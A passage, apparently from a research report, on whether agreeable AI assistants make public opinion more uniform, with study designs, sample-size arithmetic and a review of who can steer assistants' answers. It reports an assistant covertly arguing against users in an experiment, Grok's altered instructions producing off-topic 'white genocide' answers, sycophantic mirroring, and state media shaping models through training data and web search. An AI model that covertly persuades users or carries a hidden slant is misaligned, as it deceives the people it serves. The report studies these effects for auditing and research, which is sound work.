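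On a single scale, the average difference between pairs says nearly the same thing as the standard deviation. It is more useful for things that have no average, such as the reasons people give. Thejaswi and colleagues use a version of it for writing style, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two lists of proportions with the list halfway between them:

divergence = ½ × (distance of the first list from the midpoint) + ½ × (distance of the second list from the midpoint).

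The "distance" here is the average, over one person's list, of the logarithm of the ratio of that person's proportion to the midpoint's. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. If half of one person's reasons for opposing rent control concern cost and half concern fairness, while another's are split evenly between fairness and freedom, the divergence is 0.5. It would fall to 0 if both came to give the same mixture of all three, even though neither had changed position on rent control.

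Thejaswi and colleagues also track how far each writer is from their own personalised model, and how far the personalised models are from one another. The first distance is easy to misread in studies of opinion, because it can shrink when the user moves towards the assistant or when the assistant learns to mirror the user. Researchers should therefore get the assistant's default position from an account with no history and measure the user's distance from that.

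Surveys need a separate question about certainty, such as how sure people are on a scale from 0 to 100. Asking about behaviour also helps, because people's actions can differ from their stated opinions. Ellul had friends who praised state schools in the usual phrases but sent their own children to private ones.

Researchers could measure the range of arguments by asking people to list, without using AI, every reason they can think of on each side of a question. The number of reasons per person shows whether individuals can still argue the other side, and the number of different reasons across the whole group shows whether the society can. An assistant that gave everyone the same four reasons might raise the first number and lower the second. Open questions like this also partly address Ellul's point about beliefs that surveys can't reach. For example, if researchers ask what could be done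 for a town that has lost its factory and everyone answers "retraining", the answers reveal a shared assumption that no yes-or-no question would have revealed.

### What each explanation predicts

A combination of measures can distinguish integration propaganda from rival explanations, though no single measure can. The predictions below compare people who use an assistant with similar people who don't.

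| Explanation | Spread of opinion | Gap between opposed sides | Distance from the default | Certainty | Arguments people can give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Falls slowly | Narrows | Falls | Stays high or rises | Fewer across the population, and more of them shared |
| Echo effect | Unchanged, or rises | Unchanged, or widens | Unchanged, or rises | Rises on both sides | Fewer for the other side |
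| Agitation | Usually rises, quickly | Usually widens, then fades | No fixed pattern | Jumps, then fades | A few grievances dominate |
| Learning from evidence | Falls where the evidence is good | Narrows on questions of fact | Falls only where the default is right | Rises for true beliefs, falls for false ones | More, including good objections |
| No effect | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Agitation has the least predictable effect on disagreement, because a campaign that rouses everyone against the same enemy would also reduce disagreement for a while. Researchers could tell this drop from the effect of integration because it would happen quickly and then fade. They should also report the spread of beliefs within each side, because integration into a party or camp might barely change the total spread.

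Integration and learning are the hardest to tell apart because both reduce disagreement and can bring people closer to a popular assistant's default answer. Researchers could separate them by using questions on which auditors have found that answer to be wrong. Moving toward a wrong answer isn't learning, but it may be a sensible mistake for someone who trusts a usually reliable source. So researchers could also show everyone strong new evidence against the default answer and check whether users respond at least as readily as people who never used the assistant.

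A shift in the average doesn't show whether disagreement has fallen, since people can all move together and disagree as much as before. Disagreement can also fall without the average moving. Suppose everyone moves 3 percent of the way toward the same default. The spread falls by 3 percent wherever that default lies. If it lies one standard deviation (SD) above the population's average, the average rises by 0.03 SD. If it matches the average, the average doesn't move, so a study of averages alone would show no effect.

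The limits of a rating scale can also make opinions look more alike than they are. If an assistant pushed people who rated the tax at 1, 3, 7 and 9 up by two points on a scale that stops at 10, they would answer 3, 5, 9 and 10. The standard deviation would fall from 3.16 to 2.86, only because the most enthusiastic supporter could rise by just one point. Researchers can guard against this by using questions whose answers seldom reach the ends of the scale, or by checking that convergence also appears among people whose answers are far from the ends.

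### Trials, releases and outages

The most convincing design would be a randomised trial lasting a year or more, with a group that uses no AI. The eight-week experiment with universal basic income lacked such a group, since everyone used an assistant. The trial would also vary the assistant's agreeableness and its default lean separately. Four groups could each get an assistant that is either agreeable or blunt and leans slightly one way or the other. If agreeableness helps to spread common content, users of the agreeable versions should cluster more closely around their assistant's default than users of the blunt ones. They should cluster less closely if agreeable assistants mostly mirror their users' existing views.

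The group without AI would be the hardest to maintain. Researchers could pay people who already use assistants to stop for some months, but that may not undo the effects of years of use. People who have never used an assistant are a cleaner comparison, but they are becoming scarce and are probably unusual. Some people in each group will also ignore their instructions. If 80 percent of the group told to use an assistant and 20 percent of the group told not to actually use one, the measured effect will be about 60 percent of the real one.

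Companies could provide good evidence with little extra effort when they release features in stages. Suppose a company switches on memory for a random half of its users in January and for the rest in July. If the standard deviation of opinion falls from 2.00 to 1.92 in the first group and from 2.00 to 1.98 among those still waiting, memory has reduced it by about 3 percent. This works only if the order is random and the company changes nothing else for the first group at the same time. Simultaneous changes also affected the analysis of WildChat conversations around model updates. The comparison can last only until July, when the second group gets memory too.

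Service outages could help test whether people depend on assistants in the moment, because their timing has little to do with anyone's opinions. Researchers could check, for example, whether people give more varied reasons on a day when they can't consult an assistant. But a belief that took a year to form won't disappear in an afternoon, so an unchanged spread of opinion during an outage wouldn't be evidence against integration.

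Long-running panels could cover more people and more subjects. Researchers would survey the same people every few months and collect chat logs that the participants donated. The logs would show what people asked and what they were told, which solves television research's problem of knowing what people had been exposed to. Ellul pointed out that American services never established how many German soldiers had read their leaflets. However, people who agree to share their conversations may be unusual, and they may talk differently once they know someone will read them. Ellul described researchers who tried to measure reactions to films with noise meters in theatres, until the audiences noticed and changed their behaviour.

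Even with perfect logs, comparing people who discuss politics with an assistant to those who don't could mislead, because the two groups already differ. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* offers a partial solution. The researchers replayed conversations from before the experiment with the persuasive instructions added, to see how often each person's usual questions would have given the assistant a chance to persuade them. This predicts exposure from habits that the treatment couldn't have affected. Researchers could do the same with an ordinary assistant by replaying old questions and recording how strongly the answers lean toward the default.

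All of these designs require knowing the assistant's default answers. Existing audits mostly record those answers at one time, but defaults can change with each release. Auditors would need to ask the same questions many times every month, from accounts with no history, and keep all the answers. This archive would also allow a strong test of whether assistants shape opinion. If an assistant's default on rent control moved from 4 to 6 in March, its users' opinions should move the same way over the next few months, while those of a rival's users should not. Few people choose an assistant for its view of rent control, so differences in who uses each product would not easily explain that pattern.

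### How many people would it take?

Small effects need large samples. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, which means that if the effect is real, eight trials out of ten would find it at the usual 5 percent level of significance. For a difference in averages between two equal groups, the number needed in each is

2 × 7.85 / (difference in SDs)².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², using the values for the two standards just mentioned. By this formula, detecting a shift of 0.034 SD, the effect of eight weeks of quiet argument, requires about 13,600 people per group.

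For a change in the standard deviation itself, when opinions follow a bell curve, the number is

7.85 / (logarithm of the ratio of the two SDs)².

Detecting a 3 percent fall, which gives a ratio of 0.97 and a natural logarithm of −0.0305, requires about 8,460 people per group. So a loss of disagreement is no harder to detect than a similarly sized shift in the average, although researchers rarely look for it.

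The number of people needed depends heavily on how opinions are distributed. When people are divided into two camps, a sample gives a more precise estimate of the spread, because less depends on how many rare extremists it happens to include. If opinions were distributed like the ratings 1, 3, 7 and 9, about 1,500 people per group would be enough, compared with 8,460 for a bell curve. Careless answers increase the number needed. If a fifth of the variance in answers is random noise, a real fall of 3 percent in the spread of opinion appears as a fall of 2.4 percent, and the number needed with a bell curve rises to about 13,400.

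Asking people the same question before the trial reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the difference between their answers afterwards was already there at the start. If r is the correlation between people's first and last answers, the number needed to detect an effect on the average answer is multiplied by 1 − r², and the number needed to detect an effect on the spread of answers is multiplied by 1 − r⁴.

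| Correlation between first and last answers | People per group to detect a 0.034 SD shift in the average | People per group to detect a 3% fall in the SD |
|---|---|---|
| No first measurement | 13,600 | 8,460 |
| 0.8 | 4,900 | 5,000 |
| 0.9 | 2,600 | 2,900 |

Measuring people's beliefs at the start helps less with estimating how widely those beliefs vary later, because starting beliefs predict where each person will finish better than they predict how far apart everyone will be.

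The researchers in the universal basic income experiment measured opinions up to six times before it began. With 2,566 people in the final comparison, their estimate had a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.018 SD. Without those earlier measurements, it would have been roughly 0.04 SD. Even so, an effect had to be about 0.05 SD or more for the experiment to have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting it, by the same two-sided standard.

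Asking about more subjects may be the easiest improvement. By the same arithmetic, about 1,150 people per group would be enough to detect an average 3 percent fall in spread across 20 questions whose answers are weakly correlated (about 0.3), even without a first measurement. Asking about many subjects also suits the theory better, since integration should affect many beliefs a little. The researchers must choose the questions and the combined test beforehand, because testing 20 unrelated questions separately would give them a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" change even if nothing had happened.

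Recruitment would still be difficult. To get 3,160 participants for the universal basic income experiment, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters, or almost 1,600 per participant. At that rate, recruiting two groups of 8,460 would take about 27 million emails.

Some of those people would also drop out. In that experiment, 81 percent of each group answered the final survey, so dropouts probably didn't distort the comparison. Uneven dropout can especially distort a study of how much opinions vary. If an assistant annoyed people with extreme views and they left, the remaining users would look more alike even though none of them had changed their minds. Researchers should check whether the people who drop out of one group started with more extreme opinions than those who drop out of the other.

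### When users influence everyone else

People who use assistants talk to people who don't. They also write articles, teach classes and run meetings. If an assistant changes how they think about rent control, some of that change will reach non-users, so comparing the two groups will understate the effect.

Suppose an assistant reduces the spread of opinion among its users by 3 percent, and conversation with those users reduces it by 2 percent among everyone else. The whole population has become more alike, but users and non-users differ by only about 1 percent. Detecting that difference would take around 75,000 people per group, instead of the 8,460 needed to detect a 3 percent difference. If users passed on the full effect, the groups would not differ at all, and a trial comparing them could not detect the effect at any size. Ellul's objection to control groups holds here, because the assistant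 has influenced the control group too.

Researchers can test whether an assistant's influence spreads to non-users by randomising whole communities, such as towns or schools, as well as individuals. They would offer the assistant to 20 percent of people in some towns and 80 percent in others. If non-users' beliefs became more alike in the 80 percent towns than in the 20 percent towns, the influence must have reached them through other people.

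This design needs a larger sample, because people in the same town resemble one another and so provide less independent information. With 100 participants per town, and 2 percent of the variation in opinion lying between towns, detecting a given shift in the average takes about three times as many people. The design also requires towns where most people don't yet use an assistant. Once no such towns remain, researchers will have to compare heavy users with light ones, as Gerbner did with television, and argue about what else makes them different. Surveys taken before then, with questions that researchers can repeat word for word years later, would at least record how much people used to disagree.

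## Who could steer beliefs through an agreeable assistant, and what limits them?

A company can steer beliefs by changing its assistant's instructions or training. A government can do it through law and the media it controls, and outside groups can plant web pages for assistants to find. There is evidence that all of these methods change assistants' answers. Audits, competition and users' distrust limit steering, but they work best when users can see the steering and dislike it.

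### The company behind the assistant

The best-known example of crude steering involves Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI changed Grok's standing instructions. Grok then began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service's new name, as Newsday (2025) reported. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent it a photograph from a dog show and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Chatbots normally vary their answers, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that somebody had written the response into its instructions.

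xAI said that an employee had made the change without authorisation. It promised to publish Grok's instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review. The company had also blamed an employee in February, when Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

People noticed quickly because the answers had nothing to do with their questions. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have seen the altered answers, and those who did would have had less reason for suspicion. The episode shows how easily one person could change what a popular assistant told everybody, but it is poor evidence about whether the public would detect a more careful attempt.

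The *New York Times* later put 41 political questions to Grok under instructions that xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July 2025, the changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Earlier that month, Grok had praised Hitler while under instructions to be "politically incorrect", which xAI then temporarily withdrew. A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

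Instructions are therefore quick and easy to change, but they give only imprecise control. Further training may give a company finer control. For instance, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues could reverse small models' political preferences by training them on a different encyclopedia.

### What governments require

China's rules come closest to requiring integration propaganda by law. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023, cover services for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to "uphold core socialist values". It forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability, as well as content that many other countries restrict, such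 as the promotion of terrorism.

Two of the five conditions for integration propaganda, common content and stabilisation, are therefore legal duties in China. But the law can't guarantee that users' beliefs change, and a company can obey much of it by having its assistant refuse to answer, though silence was also part of Goebbels's method. Enforcement is uncertain too. CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts of *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a more detailed safety standard for generative AI, while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

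China's separate rules for AI that imitates a human personality took effect in July 2026. They apply to services with continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions, and include content requirements and anti-addiction measures, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A state that controlled a popular AI companion would not need the many loyal leaders that Mao's study groups required, but nobody has shown that a chatbot can produce the same conviction as a group of neighbours.

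The main American rule, Executive Order 14319, covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. Trump signed it in July 2025. It requires these models to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Because a model could still give conservative answers to an official who asked for them, the order restricts hidden defaults more than mirroring of a user's views. Its example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated mainly with the left, so officials might not enforce neutrality equally against both sides.

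A government's restrictions can also affect people in other countries. The Meta Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online speech, gave ten commercial models seven kinds of request from a user in Australia, such as to write a critical pamphlet or a limerick. Tang (2026), in *Meta Oversight Board study*, reports that the models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in places such as Japan and the United States than those in countries that punish such criticism. Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles III but not against China's leader or Thailand's king. The board could not determine the cause, which might be the training data or the companies' caution about legal risk.

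### How state media enter the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced one likely route, through training text. They searched the Chinese part of a large open collection of training text for passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of them in the collection.

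The researchers then trained a small open model further on scripted articles. After training on 6,400 articles, the model gave answers to questions in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than its earlier answers almost 80 percent of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

The researchers could test a commercial model only indirectly. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then showed pairs of answers to nine people who didn't know which was which. These people judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for questions that weren't about China. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their own borders, the less press freedom a country had, the more the models tended to favour its government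 in its own language.

People who share a language could therefore get the same default view, one that favours their own government. That would suit integration propaganda better than a single worldwide bias, because it would support the existing order in each country. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional, and the comparison across countries shows only a correlation.

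English is much less exposed to state media. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that state media supplied only 0.19 percent of the pages in a large English web collection in 2025, compared with 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages. But the share of English state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Most of the recent rise happened because independent broadcasters, such as public-service channels, blocked the programs that collect web text to protect their work from AI companies.

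### Sources that assistants find on the web

An assistant that searches the web can also repeat sources that were never in its training data. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely.

For *Talking points*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) investigation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of 300 responses, 18 percent cited sources tied to the Russian state. The share was 11 percent for neutral questions, 18 percent for questions that assumed a pro-Russian view and 24 percent for questions that demanded evidence for one. The wording affected ChatGPT's citations most, while Grok cited about as many of these sources for each type of question.

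In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a test of how AI models respond to claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian outlet that poses as a human rights group. Its researchers questioned five models on 50 of the outlet's claims, including one that Ukraine was processing dead soldiers into meat products. The test produced 3,000 responses, according to Miller in *AI Manipulation*. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 52 percent of the answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way. Another 30.9 percent discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 16.6 percent endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate.

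Two other tests produced higher figures. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, found state-aligned material in 57 percent of answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33 percent of the time.

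| Test | Subject of the questions | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDD | Global conflicts | State-aligned material | 57% |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | The Pravda network's claims | Repetition of a false claim | 33% |
| ISD | The war in Ukraine | A source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
| Demos | One sanctioned outlet's claims | An answer that could serve the outlet's interests | 16.6% |

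The researchers chose subjects on which propaganda was likely to appear, so none of these figures is the chance that an ordinary user will meet it. An assistant can also cite a source without endorsing it, and the label "state media" covers a wide range of outlets. The database that Li and colleagues used counts Al Jazeera and, since 2025, Voice of America as state-controlled. The Pravda result may not last, since ISD found only two links to that network. OpenAI told Euronews that it had since retired the model in the Demos test and had never used it in ChatGPT.

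Stories about dead soldiers in meat products are agitation propaganda, and they are unlikely to make a population think alike. ISD's result is more relevant to agreeable assistants. People who already leaned toward Russia's view got more Russian sources, so the outside influence reached them because the assistant tends to go along with a question. That would entrench a minority's views without making the country's beliefs more alike.

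### What holds steering back

Steering can drive users away. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, people whose assistant quietly argued against them rated it 0.12 SD more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using it. Yet they trusted it about as much and sent roughly as many messages, though few had a reason to leave because the researchers were paying them to use it. People rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.28 SD more biased, which suggests that a company would risk losing more users if its assistant argued more forcefully.

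The training on users' preferences that makes assistants agreeable may also discourage open persuasion, the most effective way to argue with users. Velez and his co-authors gave the opening messages of 437 conversations to an assistant instructed to persuade openly, and compared its replies with those of the covertly persuasive assistant. A reward model scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher.

These limits depend on users disliking attempts to steer them, and Rathje, Ye and colleagues found that people see little bias in a chatbot that agrees with them. A company that pushed users further in the direction they already leaned would probably meet little resistance, but it would mostly entrench their existing views.

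Covert steering also leaves evidence, because it has to appear in the text of the answers. If an assistant raised its subject in 3.4 percent of conversations, as the covert one did, an auditor who replayed 100 similar conversations would have a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one mention. The auditor could also compare the number of mentions with the number from an earlier version of the assistant. Steering aimed at a few people is much harder to catch. If a company steered only 1 percent of accounts, an auditor with 20 test accounts would have an 18 percent chance of including at least one of them.

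Competition between assistants helps limit steering where their answers differ, as they do on abortion, because someone who asks a second assistant may notice the first one's slant. It helps less when assistants share a slant, as six chatbots largely did in preferring existing policies, or when they all find the same planted page.

### What could weaken these limits

One dominant provider would remove much of the protection that comes from competition. Suppose everyone uses an assistant, and one company moves its own users' opinions by 0.1 standard deviations (SD). The average opinion in the population moves by 0.02 SD if the company has a fifth of all users, and by 0.08 SD if it has four fifths. In the second case, there are also fewer rivals whose answers could expose the change.

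Personal agents that act without waiting for a question could remove another limit. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases unprompted, through accounts the user connects. In December 2026, they became available to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Their main competitor is Meta's Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts.

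The covert assistant in the eight-week experiment had to wait for a conversation to give it an opening for its argument. It reached only about 32 new people a week before the researchers began to prompt economic topics, and without those prompts it would have needed 11 more weeks to reach as many people as it did. An agent that writes the morning summary or starts the conversation can create such openings every day. But in the experiment, people who heard more of these brief arguments didn't shift their views more than people who heard fewer, so extra openings might annoy people instead of persuading them.

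Agents could also influence what people do without changing what they think. An agent that chooses a news subscription or drafts a letter to a landlord makes many small decisions that its user may just approve. If it always picks the conventional option, people's habits could become more alike before their opinions do. No study has measured this for Dots or Muse. Agents with years of memory and many connected accounts will be harder to leave, unless users can take that information to a competitor.

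### Remedies and the trade-off between them

Developers can train models to be less sycophantic, as Cheng, Yu and colleagues did with a small model. Nobody has tested how such training affects a population's beliefs over several months.

Published tests of political even-handedness can reveal unequal treatment. In 2025, Anthropic released one that compares replies to matched requests from opposite political sides. A test limited to American parties would miss differences like those the Oversight Board found between countries. An assistant that always agreed with the user could also pass, by writing equally enthusiastic essays for both sides. Developers therefore need a separate test of whether an answer changes when only the user's stated opinion changes.

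Another proposal is to show users several views at once. Ghosh and colleagues recommend this but acknowledge that researchers mostly evaluate such designs with automatic scores or expert ratings, not with real users. They also cite evidence that a model can drift from an assigned persona within about eight turns. The quality of the views also matters. When Li and colleagues gave four older models articles from the state media of every country claiming a territory, the answers were more consistent across languages than when each model saw only one country's media, but they agreed less with Wikipedia about who controlled the territory.

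Letting users switch off memory helps less, since memory tilted ChatGPT's answers only slightly in the Princeton election test. Switching it off removes some mirroring of the user's views but can't reveal or correct a slant in the answers everyone gets.

Independent audits have the best record of finding problems. Auditors found Grok's slant by comparing instructions from different dates, the influence of state media by comparing languages, and the reluctance to criticise by comparing countries. Auditors need complete records and access to the products people actually use. Willison, a software developer, noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic answers in July 2025 was missing from the instructions the company had published. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher whom Tang interviewed, suggests regular audits in several languages and wants developers to stop treating thousands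 of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent sources.

Auditing an assistant's default becomes more important as the assistant becomes less agreeable, because mirroring users' views shields them from the default as well as from correction. In the small model of repeated advice, suppose opinions average 5 and a company quietly moves its assistant's default from 5 to 7. Over 50 consultations, users again move a twentieth of the way toward each reply.

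| Degree of mirroring | Spread of opinion left | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 61% | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 6.4 |
| 0 | 8% | 6.8 |

Cutting the mirroring from 0.8 to 0.5 nearly doubles the effect of the company's change and leaves less than half as much disagreement. The numbers are illustrative, but the direction of these effects holds as long as people give each reply the same weight.

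The trade-off is smallest on questions of fact, where a less sycophantic assistant can follow the evidence instead of a fixed position. On questions of value, a developer could have the assistant challenge weak arguments on every side without recommending a conclusion. The choice of arguments would still be a kind of default, so auditors would need to check which ones the assistant leaves out.
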